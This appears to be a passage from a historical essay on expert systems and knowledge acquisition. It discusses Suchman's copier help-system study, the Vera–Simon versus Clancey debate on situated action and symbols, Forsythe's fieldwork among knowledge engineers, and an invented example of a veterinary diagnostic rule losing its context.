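The help system worked badly when a user's action undid an earlier step. In their first attempt, Jean and her partner were told to slide the document cover to the left, but closed the entire feeder instead. Because the feeder was now down, the program returned to the instruction to raise it. Jean took the change of display to mean that they "must have done that". Her partner was uneasy and said she hadn't slid anything to the left and had "just banged it down". Suchman observes that this loop has no close equivalent in conversation, where a person who repeats a request after getting an answer usually wants a better answer and does not mean that the answer has erased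 the previous exchange.

Another pair caught in the same loop tried to work out why the instruction was repeated. According to the display, raising the feeder allowed the user to put the document on the glass, and one of them concluded that their document must be lying on the glass incorrectly. The program could not detect the document. She had attributed a purpose to the repeated instruction that it did not have, and the designers had similarly attributed a plan to her.

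Coincidence could make the machine seem to respond to what users said. One user read that she needed the part for bound documents, and just as she began to ask where it was, a picture of it appeared. The display had changed because the machine had finished setting its control panel, but the picture looked like an answer to her question.

### The false alarm

Suchman names two kinds of breakdown. In a false alarm, the user has done the right thing but takes the result as evidence of a mistake.

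Two people wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page, and one sheet came out. One of them said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." One sheet was the correct result, because they were still making the unbound master from which the five copies would be made. An earlier display had explained these two stages, but it had evidently not changed what they expected.

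The display now instructed them to slide the cover to the right and remove the original. This was the correct next step, but they wanted to know how to get the missing copies. One asked, "What do we do then?" and both studied the display through a long pause. The program offered no remedy because it had not detected a fault.

The misunderstanding lasted. Later in the session, the same pair guessed that the copier would produce the other four copies by itself. They waited 11 seconds, then decided they would probably have to go through the whole procedure five times.

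### The garden path

In a garden path, the user makes a mistake that neither she nor the program detects, and the next instruction appears to confirm that all is well. One user wanted four copies of a three-page unbound document but put only the first page in the feeder. The instruction on the display was to put in all the pages, but neither she nor her partner seems to have consulted it. When the sensor registered paper in the feeder, the program displayed the Start button. She pressed it, and the copier made four copies of page one.

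She asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display. Someone who knew the copier would have understood from her question that she had more pages and was feeding them one at a time. The display showed that the copies had been made, which was true under both her understanding of the job and the designer's.

She took out the first page and put in the second. The program could not finish the job until the feeder was empty, so when it detected paper there again, it displayed the instruction to remove the originals. She read this as a description of what she had just done. She replied that she had moved the original and put in the next one, and waited for the copier to continue.

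A better sensor might have prevented this particular error. Suchman concedes that it is easy to imagine a test for more than one page in the feeder. The form even had a question about roughly how many images the user wanted to copy, so a copier that could count the sheets could have compared the two numbers. She replies that such a test is a substitute for hearing what the user says, and that some versions of the problem will be easier to test for than others. The garden path therefore illustrates well what the program lacked, but it does not show that designers could never supply it.

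### What the recordings support

The recordings show that the program responded wrongly to people because its designers had assumed that users would be following its plan. This conclusion is firmer than most about why a conversation went wrong, because Suchman did not have to guess why the program responded as it did. She could compare the users' words with the written conditions that produced each display and identify where they diverged.

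The study provides much less information about how common these failures were, because she chose the excerpts to illustrate kinds of trouble and did not count successes and failures. She also did not compare the help system with a different program or with written instructions for the same tasks. The system may have been considerably better than a manual despite these failures.

The recordings also do not show that the users lacked plans. The woman on the garden path seems to have had a definite plan to copy page one four times, then page two, then page three. She acted on it before any instruction appeared, and looked to the display only for confirmation. If she had expected to load all the pages together, she would presumably have done so. Her case fits Suchman's view that plans are resources for action, but a defender of the planning model would also expect this behaviour from someone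 who had formed the wrong plan. The defender could conclude that the designers needed a better way to recognise users' plans.

Fikes's slides note that a user's description of a task evolves as she discovers what the copier can and can't do and how long things take. The program therefore let her revise the form, which would help someone who decided that two-sided copies were not worth the wait. But Jean and her partner still wanted the copies they had wanted from the start, so they had no obvious reason to revise their description of the job.

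The copier study also concerns a different problem from the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The program misapplied facts about the copier because it had a poor description of what the user was doing. The instructions themselves were correct, and there is no sign that the program's builders had failed to get the necessary facts.

### Can novices tell us about experts?

Suchman argued that observers can see work in first-time users that is hard to see in proficient ones. A person who uses the copier every day closes the right cover without comment, so an observer may think there was nothing to work out. A novice has to connect the words "document cover" with one of several moving parts, and the camera records how she does it.

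But practice may remove this work instead of hiding it. A regular user no longer has to ask which part is the cover, just as a fluent reader no longer sounds out each letter. Suchman herself says that users become proficient partly by discovering that the system responds to actions and never to assertions. The novices had not yet learned this, so some of their trouble came from inexperience. Recordings of them are therefore poor evidence of what a lung physiologist or any other specialist does after years of practice.

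Because the machine had access to so little of what users did, an expert who departed from the plan for a good reason would leave the same few traces as a novice who departed from it by mistake, and the program would treat them alike. Unlike the novice, the expert would know how to recover. She might close the small cover over an empty glass to get past an unwanted instruction, as Jean almost managed to do.

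Suchman had better evidence about practised workers from an earlier study in PARC's accounting office. In *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability*, an interview recorded in 1999, Suchman (2000) recalled how the staff processed expense reports and bills. She had recorded them at work because she knew she would miss the details if she only watched. She found that the written procedures described the finished file more than the steps for making it. Auditors could pull any file, so the staff worked to produce files that an informed reader could take as a record of work done according to procedure. To do this, they had to judge how the policy applied in each case.

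This supports the claim that experienced people also do work that their procedures leave out. The evidence is limited because it comes from her recollection in an interview about twenty years later, and expense claims differ greatly from medical diagnosis. Still, the office shows how skilled staff can produce an orderly account as part of their job. An auditor could learn from the file that a payment was legitimate, but little about how the clerk had decided that it was.

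## The reply from symbolic AI: working programs as evidence

The copier's help system was one program with few sensors, and its failures do not show whether a better program built on the same general principles would have coped. Vera and Simon (1993) replied in *Situated Action*, published in *Cognitive Science*, that such programs already existed. Herbert Simon was a founder of AI, and Alonso Vera was a psychologist at the same university, Carnegie Mellon. They were answering a group of writers, including Suchman, who doubted that intelligence consists mainly in processing symbols. These writers did not all agree with one another, and Vera and Simon warned that some might not accept every claim they attacked. The strongest claims were that situated action needs no internal representation of the world and uses no symbols.

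### What counts as a symbol system

Vera and Simon define a physical symbol system as one with a memory that stores symbols, processes that turn sensory input into symbols, and processes that turn symbols into movement. A symbol is a pattern that stands for something. The system must be able to tell whether two patterns are the same, behave differently depending on the result, and use a pattern to access the thing it stands for.

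For example, when a woman sees a cat, her memory may form a symbol that stands for the animal, not for the English word. The symbol gives her access to what she remembers about cats. Another symbol, which stands for stroking, can then start her hand moving.

This definition doesn't require words or awareness. An experienced driver rounds a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, much as Suchman's blind man stops noticing his cane. Vera and Simon accept this description, but only as an account of what the driver notices. They write his skill as a rule, "If the road curves to the left—turn to the left", which has the same if-then form as PUFF's rules. He is also unaware of the extensive processing his visual system does to recognise the bend.

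A symbol system also doesn't have to plan. It can work out a plan by manipulating an internal picture of the situation, respond immediately to what it perceives, or alternate between perceiving, thinking and acting without a long-term plan. Vera and Simon say that people and programs often act without planning, so an unplanned action is not evidence against their theory.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had written in 1986 that the symbolic approach assumes a well-defined set of alternatives, which a programmer has to specify in advance. Vera and Simon similarly replied that this was a misrepresentation, because researchers had built many programs that continually revised their description of the problem and of the available options.

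### Plans that expect to be revised

Vera and Simon took Suchman to hold that a plan has no causal relation to the action that follows. They quoted her 1987 remark that canoeists in rapids "effectively abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available". They thought a canoeist would be foolish to set out if she was likely to have to abandon her plan. They added that stunt men often say planning is 99 per cent of the work in a stunt. The stunt men's claim is weak evidence, because it is practitioners' description of their own work, and the value of such descriptions as evidence was in dispute.

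Their better argument is that most human plans are strategies, which make each action depend on what the person finds when she gets there. A good plan for canoeing through rapids gives a broad path that follows the main currents and avoids the obvious rocks. If something unexpected comes up, the canoeist avoids it first and then tries to get back to the path.

They also point out that a chess master may look many moves ahead to choose one. After his opponent replies, he analyses the position again and may play none of the later moves he foresaw. Those moves still affected the game, because he would have chosen a different move if he had foreseen a worse continuation. A plan can therefore cause an action even when most of it is never carried out, and an observer who checked only whether the player followed his plan would miss this.

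### A program that fights fires and a program that plays a video game

Phoenix, which Paul Cohen and colleagues described in 1989, is one of the planning programs that Vera and Simon offer as evidence. It directs bulldozers, crews and aircraft against simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. One part of the program, the Fireboss, has a map of the whole park but no sensors, so it gets all its other information from the rest of the units.

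Each bulldozer has two largely independent components. The slower one, the planner, selects a plan from a library and schedules its actions, which may span several hours. The faster one consists of reflexes that work in seconds and keep the bulldozer away from the flames. For example, a plan might require two bulldozers to meet at one side of the fire. If the wind changes, a reflex sends one of them away without waiting for the planner, whose record of that bulldozer's position is then wrong. The planner gets the new position at the next routine check, then works out new actions or selects a different plan.

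Phoenix shows that a program can have plans without following them blindly. This doesn't answer the copier study, because Phoenix never has to work out what a person is trying to do. Everything that affects the outcome, including the wind, is in the simulation, and the program can get information about it. In the copier study, Jean and her partner had moved on to a different stage of their job, and the copier had no sensor that could detect the change.

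Pengi, which Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote in 1987, is a program from the situated-action side of the debate. It plays a video game in which a penguin runs through a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees that it can kill by kicking blocks at them. Agre and Chapman, who cited Suchman, wanted a player that made no explicit plans and kept no model of the maze. Pengi applies rules, such as running away when chased, to things it identifies by their part in the action, like "the block I'm pushing" or "the bee that is chasing me". If another bee takes over the chase, it becomes "the bee that is chasing me", and the same rule applies to it.

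Agre and Chapman argued that Pengi's descriptions weren't symbols in the traditional sense, because none of them was attached to a fixed object. Vera and Simon replied that the words "this" and "she" also change what they refer to, yet English is still considered symbolic. Pengi counts as symbolic under their definition because it sorts what is on the screen into kinds and acts on the result. Vera had also helped model an expert player of Super Mario Bros. 3 in Soar, a standard symbolic system, using similar descriptions such as "closest enemy".

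They doubted that Pengi's method would extend to harder tasks, since the game shows everything on one screen and the player controls only the penguin. But even by their account, Pengi behaves sensibly without a plan. That supports a good part of what Suchman said about everyday action, whether or not Pengi contains symbols.

### What a person can report

Symbolic theories generally make no assumption about which processing is conscious, with one exception. Vera and Simon hold that people are generally conscious of the symbols in short-term memory, the few items they are attending to at any moment, and can often report them. People usually can't report the processing that put those symbols there. Someone who recognises a friend in a crowd is aware of the friend, but not of the features by which she recognised him.

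Under this theory, a person's account of her thinking can be some evidence of what caused her actions. The rules in these programs test what is in short-term memory, so if she accurately reports what she has in mind, her next step may depend on what she reports. A physiologist who says "I was wondering about emphysema, so I looked at the lung capacity" could be reporting a goal that actually led him to check that measurement.

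He would still leave out most of the process. If the pattern of readings simply looked like emphysema to him, he could report the conclusion, but any list of the features that prompted it might be a guess. Vera and Simon also say that steps drop out of awareness as people practise them, so he may be least able to report the parts of his work that he does best. Some of the symbols he is aware of may be pictures or diagrams, which he has to translate into sentences for an interviewer. Simon and K. Anders Ericsson had already described when such reports can be trusted.

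Feigenbaum remarked that the expert knows more than he is aware of knowing, which is what a symbolic theory would predict. An engineer who accepts the theory has reason to take an expert's answers seriously, but not to expect them to be complete.

### The replies in the same issue

Suchman replied briefly in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Vera and Simon had quoted a sentence from her 1987 book in which she called plans "constituent of practical action", but not "the generative mechanism" of it.

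Another respondent, Clancey (1993), thought that Vera and Simon had misread Suchman. In a reply also titled *Situated Action*, he wrote that she was explaining how people use plans in everyday activity and had never called plans irrelevant. He said she rejected the view that a hidden plan comes between perceiving and moving every time someone acts.

William Clancey, who had built expert systems himself, mainly objected that Vera and Simon used the word "symbol" for different kinds of things. A sentence on a page is a symbol that someone perceives and interprets. A person can also represent something to herself, by picturing it or talking silently. A pattern of activity in her brain is different from both, because she doesn't perceive or read it. Similarly, a biologist may treat a stretch of DNA as a code, but the organism that carries it doesn't interpret it as meaning anything. Clancey accused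 Vera and Simon of attributing the properties of written symbols to the brain.

He illustrated the difference with MYCIN, the program on infectious diseases whose inference software PUFF reused. MYCIN's rules treat a pregnant woman as a "compromised host", meaning a patient with weakened defences. If a patient has missed a period, the doctor using the program has to decide whether to count her as pregnant, and MYCIN applies its rule to whatever the doctor enters. Clancey concluded that expert systems work partly because their users supply judgement that the rules do not contain.

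The same argument changed Clancey's view of knowledge acquisition. He now cited the phrase "transfer of rule-based expertise", from the title of his 1979 dissertation, as an example of the mistake. The phrase implies that the rules are already in the expert's memory and that the engineer copies them out. Clancey thought the expert and the engineer were making a model for the first time, often inventing the terms for it as they went. The rules might be very useful, but that was no reason to think the expert had been following them.

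But Clancey saw what people say as more than commentary. He wrote that "my speaking now affects what I do later". A cook who says "I'll do the sauce first" changes how she sees the kitchen and what she reaches for. On this view, her sentence can help cause the meal without being a copy of an instruction already stored in her head.

Slezak's review of the exchange, *Situated Cognition* (1994), describes the other two replies. As he reads them, *Situativity and Symbols* (Greeno and Moore, 1993) objects to the assumption that mental representations resemble the symbols people use to communicate, but does not deny that people have mental representations. *The Symbolic Worldview* (Agre, 1993) presents the dispute as a clash of worldviews, a view Slezak thought had some justification.

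In their rejoinder to Clancey, Vera and Simon distinguished five categories of symbol and denied having confused them. They said all five were patterns that denote something. They complained that Clancey's assertions were "almost entirely unbuttressed by empirical evidence" and recommended that psychologists "get out of the armchair".

Slezak thought many of Vera and Simon's criticisms were just but that they had missed Clancey's point. A word denotes something because people use and understand it, but nobody reads the patterns in a brain, so a separate explanation is needed of how those patterns come to denote anything. In their original article, Vera and Simon had proposed that perception and movement connect the patterns to the world. Slezak replied that philosophers had worked on the problem for years and agreed on little except that they had no adequate account. He also found this confusion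 between words and brain patterns stated openly by Allen Newell, Simon's long-standing collaborator, who had argued for symbol systems in the mind on the grounds that people use symbols all the time, such as books, or a fish for Christianity.

### What they disagreed about

Vera and Simon agreed with their critics about what Pengi did, but not about whether it used symbols. Watching the program play could not settle the question because the two sides defined the word differently. Vera and Simon applied "symbol" to any pattern that stands for something, while their critics wanted to reserve it for something narrower. Clancey objected to the broad use on practical grounds, arguing that a term that covers vending machines, expert systems, cats and people does little to help anyone design a better robot.

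Whether a canoeist's plan affects her course is a question of fact, which an investigator could test by assigning canoeists different routes before they set off and filming where they go. By 1993 the two sides disagreed about this less than their tone suggested, since both accepted that people make plans, depart from them and rely on skills they can't describe. They differed more seriously about the brain. Vera and Simon thought it stores strategies and retrieves them, whereas Clancey, following the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, thought it forms each coordination of perception and movement anew. This is also a question of fact, but neither side could settle it with the programs under discussion, and Clancey called his own account a highly simplified set of hypotheses.

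Much of the remaining dispute was about what a theory of action should explain. Vera and Simon wanted to explain how someone with certain knowledge solves a given problem. For many purposes, they wrote, it does not matter where the knowledge came from, as long as the program's knowledge base matches what the person knows. Clancey wanted to know how people come to see something as a problem in the first place, and how they make the descriptions that programmers put into knowledge bases. He objected that Phoenix starts with a finished description of the fire-fighter's world and so leaves out how a fire-fighter notices that something is wrong.

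The two aims can both be legitimate. But a knowledge engineer can't take the knowledge base as given, because the job is to produce it. Vera and Simon's programs had little bearing on whether an expert's interview answers were the right material for building a knowledge base.

### What a matching program can show

Vera and Simon describe two programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

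One program works from a list of goals in its memory. To move three disks, it sets goals to move the top two out of the way, move the largest, and then move the two on top of it. It breaks up each two-disk problem in the same way, and it never has to look at the puzzle. The other program keeps no list of goals. It looks for the largest disk not yet on the target peg and tries to move it there. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of those aside, and so on until it finds a disk that can move. It moves that disk and then looks at the puzzle again.

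With three disks in the usual starting position, both programs make the same seven moves, so a record of the moves wouldn't show which program made them. But if an experimenter shifts a disk halfway through, the program with the list continues down its list and goes wrong, while the program that looks continues correctly from the new position.

Vera and Simon presented the second program as proof that a symbol system can carry out situated action. It is proof under their definition of situated action, and one working example is enough to refute a claim that no such program is possible. Clancey objected that situated action, as he understood it, always involves learning, and that this program does not learn.

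Neither program shows how people solve the puzzle. To find that out, an investigator needs evidence that can distinguish between the candidate processes, such as the effect of an interruption, the mistakes people make or what they say while working. Vera and Simon report that beginners often go by the look of the disks, then move towards planning for whole stacks as they improve. They also report that many people learn a rhythm for which disk to move next, which interruptions easily upset. People came to rely more on plans as they gained skill in this task, unlike a driver learning to steer, who comes to rely on them less. An expert at the puzzle may therefore have more to report than a beginner, because she has more goals in mind.

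Jill Larkin, who wrote a program that relied on visible information, recorded 100 errors that people made while making coffee. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something they needed to know, such as whether the pot was already full. People who rely on looking instead of keeping track in their heads would be expected to make these mistakes, so the errors are better evidence for her program than its ability to make coffee.

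Vera also did fieldwork. In *Situated Decision-Making and Recognition-Based Learning*, Vera, Lewis and Lerch (1993) studied supervisors who assigned workers and sorting programs to machines in a large mail-sorting plant. The researchers spent six months learning how the plant worked, then followed six supervisors through entire ten-hour shifts and coded 5,570 of their activities. Experienced and less experienced supervisors both spent about 72 per cent of their time looking for information. But when they talked to other supervisors, the experienced ones asked roughly twice as often (26 per cent against 13) about operations earlier in the process, which would show what mail was coming.

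Observation couldn't establish why, because the experienced supervisors might have known more or might just have had more friends to ring. So the team built a simulation of a night shift, using mail volumes from a real day, and had supervisors run it without their colleagues. The team concluded that experience had improved the supervisors' performance by changing how they searched for information, not by giving them better decision rules. A knowledge engineer who asked these supervisors how they assigned mail to machines might have recorded their rules correctly and still missed most of what separated the experts from the novices.

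## Fieldwork in AI laboratories: how knowledge engineers treated experts' answers

Vera's team learned what set experienced mail supervisors apart by following them through whole shifts. Knowledge engineers mostly relied on interviews. Forsythe (1993), in *Engineering Knowledge*, attributed this to their view of knowledge as something experts carry in their heads, are aware of and can state as general rules. Interviews are a sensible way to collect such knowledge, but if the engineers' view was wrong, even well-conducted interviews could lead them to encode something other than what the expert does.

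### An anthropologist among the engineers

Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers in several academic laboratories. She spent 1987–88 as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, which had grown out of the group that built MYCIN and PUFF. Her collaborators there included Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had helped lead the MYCIN project.

Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) reported on an anthropological study of how engineers got knowledge from experts. Their paper, *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, described pitfalls in interviewing technique and in conceptual approach. An engineer who asks "And then you'd check the blood pressure, I suppose?" has supplied the answer herself, a problem of technique that training could fix. The question "What rules do you use?" may be perfectly phrased, but an engineer who asks it has assumed that the expert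 uses rules, which is a conceptual problem. Forsythe's 1993 article is mainly about conceptual problems.

In *Nontechnical problems in knowledge engineering*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1992) argued that technically trained staff may have more trouble recognising and solving a project's nontechnical problems than its technical ones. For example, an engineer whose program gives a wrong diagnosis is more likely to look for a faulty rule than to wonder whether she should have spoken to a nurse as well as a doctor.

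Forsythe also worked within a project to build a system that would educate people about migraine. *Using ethnography to build a working system* (Forsythe, 1992) describes what ethnography contributed in the first year of the three-year project. She expected that people would be more willing to use such systems if the builders understood users' needs and the setting in which they would use the systems.

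This work let her see parts of system-building that a visitor would have missed, but it also gave her a stake in the outcome, because a project would have less need of an anthropologist if interviews were good enough. Her observations should not be dismissed for that reason, and Buchanan, who had no such stake, put his name to part of the criticism. Still, her stake makes it worth looking for support from people who were not anthropologists, and there is a fair amount of it.

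### From choosing the expert to showing him the program

Knowledge engineers first had to choose an expert to interview. Purdue University's *Knowledge Acquisition*, a set of course notes, lists good verbal communication and willingness to give the time among the qualities to look for. It also warns that the deeper an expert's knowledge, the less able he is to describe his logic. An engineer who chose experts for their verbal communication would therefore tend to pass over some of the people who knew most.

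Forsythe found that most projects used a single expert and treated his knowledge as representative of the whole field, according to Roy's summary in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a history of computing course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). PUFF fits the description, since its rules came from one lung physiologist. There were good practical reasons to consult only one expert, including the shortage of experts with time to spare, but they do not justify assuming that his knowledge represents the whole field.

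The interviews came next. The Purdue notes describe them as central to the process and likely to last many months. The engineers assumed that what the expert said in a meeting room matched what he did at work. By contrast, a major point of ethnographic approaches, according to Simonsen (1997), is that people's behaviour at work differs from their descriptions of it, so a detailed study has to include observation as well as interviews. Forsythe took a milder position than Suchman, who had ruled out interviews as the basis for her copier study. Forsythe interviewed people herself, but objected that engineers had nothing to check the answers against.

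Some people in the field made the same complaint. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of methods for acquiring knowledge, remarked that builders often tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems. The Purdue notes warn that experts tend to rationalise their knowledge when they try to describe their procedures.

The engineer next turned the answers into rules. John Fox, who worked at a cancer research laboratory in London, explained the aim in a tutorial, *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*. He wrote that the central feature of the new field was the ideal of representing knowledge explicitly, as facts, rules and other symbolic structures. Older programs had represented it as numbers or algorithms. One advantage of explicit rules is that a doctor can read PUFF's Rule 31 and object to it, which he could hardly do with a page of numerical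 code.

Someone who reads a rule can't necessarily tell where it stops being true. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), who all built systems of MYCIN's type, observed in *Expert Systems* that these systems concentrated on a single task and often left the limits of their knowledge unspecified. Forsythe later connected selective knowledge acquisition with the systems' failures on unfamiliar cases.

Finally, the engineer ran the program and showed the results to the expert. This step is the best evidence against the charge that engineers accepted whatever they heard, because in PUFF's case it exposed gaps in what the physiologist had first told them.

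Expert review is a weaker check on the rules themselves. Experts reading a rule draw on everything they know about the cases it applies to, much as the doctors who used MYCIN used their own judgement about which patients to enter as pregnant. They may approve a rule with a missing condition because the condition seems obvious to them. Running the program can reveal the gap only if someone tries a case in which the condition fails.

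### What she thought the engineers assumed

Roy lists seven contrasts that Forsythe drew between how knowledge engineers and social scientists thought about knowledge. The contrasts overlap a good deal, and some are better supported than others.

The engineers found the definition of knowledge almost obvious. They divided people into experts, who had knowledge, and novices, who lacked it. Social scientists find knowledge very hard to define, and hold that what counts as knowledge depends on the situation and the culture. On a hospital ward, for example, a consultant counts as the expert on a disease, but a nurse may know which patients hide their pain. An engineer building a program to advise on pain relief decides whose knowledge matters when she chooses whom to interview, and she may not notice that she is doing so.

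Forsythe also held that the engineers neglected tacit knowledge, partly because their techniques could bring out only what the expert was conscious of. This oversimplifies what the engineers believed. Feigenbaum, for example, recognised tacit knowledge but treated it as knowledge that nobody had stated yet. Forsythe and other social scientists thought that some of it could be seen only in practice, and had developed ways of studying it there. The two sides could therefore agree that an expert's first answers were incomplete but disagree about whether to interview the expert again or observe the expert at work.

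The engineers' third assumption was that knowledge is in the expert's mind, while social scientists place much of it in what Forsythe called the "cultural, social and organizational order". Suppose a hospital rarely gives patients the wrong dose of a drug. This is partly because the doctor knows the usual dose, but also because the prescription form has a box for the patient's weight, the pharmacist rings the ward if a figure looks odd, and a second nurse has to sign before anyone gives the injection. A program built from interviews with the doctor would contain the usual dose but not these arrangements for catching mistakes.

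The system builders Stefik and Conway had already seen that no single specialist knew how to design a whole chip. They responded by designing new methods, whereas an anthropologist would have been more inclined to study how the specialists worked together.

The engineers disagreed with Forsythe's social scientists about whether people reason by rules, rather than overlooking the issue. The engineers thought that experts reasoned in much the way their programs did, and Vera and Simon carefully defended a version of that view. The social scientists held that reasoning depends heavily on social and cultural factors. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, because a rule can mention a social fact, as in "IF the referring doctor is newly qualified, THEN repeat the test". They differ on whether anyone could list all the social facts that matter, which is the question Suchman raised with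 Garfinkel's exercise.

The last assumption is that knowledge, once written down, holds everywhere. Social scientists think knowledge is local and may become false when an engineer moves it to another place. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, pointed out that if knowledge depends mostly on context, engineers would have to change their approach to knowledge acquisition, which assumed that reusing old descriptions in new applications would save work. Builders of business systems had met a similar difficulty. Poulymenakou, Cornford and Whitley (1990), in *Pragmatic considerations for effective knowledge acquisition*, complained that current practices unduly restricted the issues engineers considered when working inside an organisation.

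### An illustration: the vet and the cow

An invented case shows what it might mean for a rule to lose its context. A knowledge engineer is building a program to diagnose sick cows, and she interviews a country vet. He says, "If she's a few days calved, off her feed and running a temperature, I'd usually be thinking womb infection, unless it's one of those farms." The engineer writes:

IF the cow calved within the last 10 days, AND the cow is not eating, AND her temperature is above 39.5°C, THEN the cow has a womb infection (certainty 0.7).

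The vet reads the rule and agrees with it, although it turns his "I'd be thinking" into a diagnosis. He meant only that he would examine the womb first. The mechanic's remark about the ignition was turned into a diagnosis in the same way.

The rule omits "unless it's one of those farms". The engineer couldn't see how to write it, and by then the vet was talking about something else. The vet meant two farms that keep poor records, where he never trusts the calving date. He was warning that the information going into the rule might be wrong, and the engineer would have learned this by asking one more question.

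The vet's answer also depended on the interview itself. The engineer had begun by saying that they would cover womb infections that afternoon, so the vet didn't mention other illnesses that produce the same signs, such as an infected udder. If she had asked him to list everything that can make a newly calved cow feverish, he would have put that near the top.

The hardest condition to recover comes from the vet's everyday work. The farmers in his district check a cow's udder before they ring him, and if it is infected, they treat the cow themselves. The vet therefore hardly ever sees a cow with these three signs and an infected udder, and he has never had to rule out the infection. He may not know that he relies on the farmers for this, because he doesn't see the cows they treat.

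Suppose farmers have called the vet to 100 cows with the three signs, and 70 of them had womb infections. His "usually" and the engineer's 0.7 come from these cases. Over the same period, the farmers dealt with another 60 cows without calling him. These cows had the same signs but only infected udders. A large dairy then installs the program and runs it on every feverish cow before anyone has looked at her. If its cows fall ill in the same proportions, the rule will apply to 160 cows for every 100 that the vet would have seen, and it will still be right about 70 of them, or 44 per cent.

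Nobody has changed the rule, and all those cows meet its three conditions. Testing the rule on the vet's old cases would not have revealed the problem, because his records contain only cows that farmers had already checked, and testing it on new cases from the same practice would not have revealed it either.

The engineer can repair the rule by adding "AND the udder is not inflamed". So the example supports the modest claim that she didn't learn from the interview or the test which condition to add, but not the stronger claim that knowledge which depends on context can't go into a rule. She might have learned the condition from a morning in the vet's office, when a farmer rang to say that he had a sick cow and had already checked her udder.

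An anthropologist could answer that the new condition raises its own questions, such as who decides that an udder is inflamed. The engineer could fairly reply that she only needs enough conditions to make the program useful on the farms that will use it. To do that, she has to know something about those farms.

### Did the engineers believe it, or did the rules require it?

Forsythe attributed the engineers' practice to their assumptions. A simpler explanation is that they looked for explicit statements because the software accepted nothing else. An engineer who believes that all knowledge consists of rules and a colleague who agrees entirely with Forsythe would both have to give the program something it can run. They might well write the same rule about the cow, and nobody could tell from the finished knowledge base which of them had written it.

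The format may even help to explain why engineers preferred to work with one expert. Suppose a second vet thinks the three signs are worth only 0.4. An engineer who wanted to respect both opinions might enter them as separate rules. MYCIN treated two rules that supported the same conclusion as separate pieces of evidence, and combined their weights by adding to the first a share of the remaining doubt:

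0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

The program would give a higher level of confidence than either vet had, even though the second was doubtful. It had no simple way to record that two experts disagreed about the same evidence, so an engineer had a technical reason to choose one expert over the other.

Roy makes the related argument that engineers who worked every day with a system that represented knowledge as formal rules came to think of knowledge in the same restricted way. In his view, they did hold the beliefs Forsythe attributed to them, and they got those beliefs from the software. This adds to her account rather than replacing it, because engineers who picked up a belief from their tools could still act on it when deciding whom to interview and what to ask.

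The rule format can't explain everything that Forsythe criticised. A rule looks the same whether its author got it from an interview or from a week of visiting farms. An engineer using MYCIN's software could have watched an expert at work and then written rules about what she saw.

Time pressure might explain the rest. Interviewing PUFF's expert was quick compared with the months Vera's team spent in the mail plant. An engineer with a deadline might choose interviews without having any view about the nature of knowledge.

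The field's response to the bottleneck fits this explanation quite well. In *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, Birmingham and Klinker (1993) wrote that building and maintaining expert systems demanded a lot of both engineers and experts, and that software tools were commonly proposed as the solution. Each tool they reviewed assumed a particular problem-solving method. A tool for diagnosis, for instance, might ask an expert to list faults and the signs of each. The vet could fill in every box and still have nowhere to mention what farmers do before they ring.

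With such a tool, the assumption about knowledge was part of the program, so the opinion of the engineer using it hardly mattered. The designer's opinion still mattered, because people who thought that much of an expert's knowledge lay in his workplace would have had less reason to expect an on-screen form to collect it, however much time the form saved.

The three explanations predict different behavior, so an investigator could try to separate them. If the format was responsible, engineers who worked with other kinds of program should have treated experts differently. If the effort of watching experts work was responsible, engineers should have gone to watch when it was easy, for example when the expert's clinic was down the corridor. If belief was responsible, they should have seen no reason to go even then. Forsythe's fieldwork is relevant to the third explanation because someone who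 spends years in a laboratory can notice that nobody suggests a visit. But this wouldn't establish the reason, because the engineers might never have thought of visiting, or they might have dropped the idea years earlier as impractical.

### From several laboratories to a profession

Fleck, who had written about the development of AI as a field, published a response to Forsythe's article in 1994. Forsythe called her reply *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*, referring to science and technology studies, the discipline whose journal had carried her article. The title suggests that she thought the dispute was at least partly about how people in that discipline understood anthropology, as well as about engineers.

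Her comparison is open to objection because it set the engineers' everyday practice beside social scientists' considered views about knowledge. Most professions would look naive by that standard. Social scientists also base studies on interviews alone, and some generalise from a few talkative informants. A fairer test would compare what engineers and social scientists do when both are short of time.

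Roy objects that Forsythe's informants seem to have known nothing of how the rest of AI thought about knowledge. As an example, he cites a 1993 article by Randall Davis and colleagues, who wrote that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and commits its author to a particular way of seeing the world. But Forsythe's article appeared the same year, so the people she had observed could not have learned from it. The remarks of Bobrow and colleagues about unstated limits are better evidence for Roy's point, because they were published in 1986 by people who were building expert systems.

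By the end of the 1980s, the field had written down several of the warnings that Forsythe thought it needed. This is evidence against the claim that knowledge engineers in general were unaware of the problem, but it is weaker evidence against her claims about what they did. A warning in course notes is itself a stated account of how to do the job, and engineers may have read it and carried on as before. According to the 1988 review, builders overvalued experts' claims, which suggests that many of them did carry on as before.

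Participant observation is good at showing gaps between what engineers say and what they do. An observer who attends the interviews can hear an engineer agree that experts rationalise and then watch her write down a rationalisation as a rule. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that this happens, and a long stay makes it less likely that the behaviour observed was unusual.

Fieldwork gives much weaker evidence of how common the practice was. Forsythe's laboratories were academic, and those she is known to have worked in had strong ties to medicine, whereas a great many expert systems came from companies. D'Agapeyeff's firm alone had built some 2,000 knowledge bases, far more than any ethnographer could have watched. An engineer writing rules about an insurance policy, where much of the knowledge is already on paper, might lose very little by relying on interviews.

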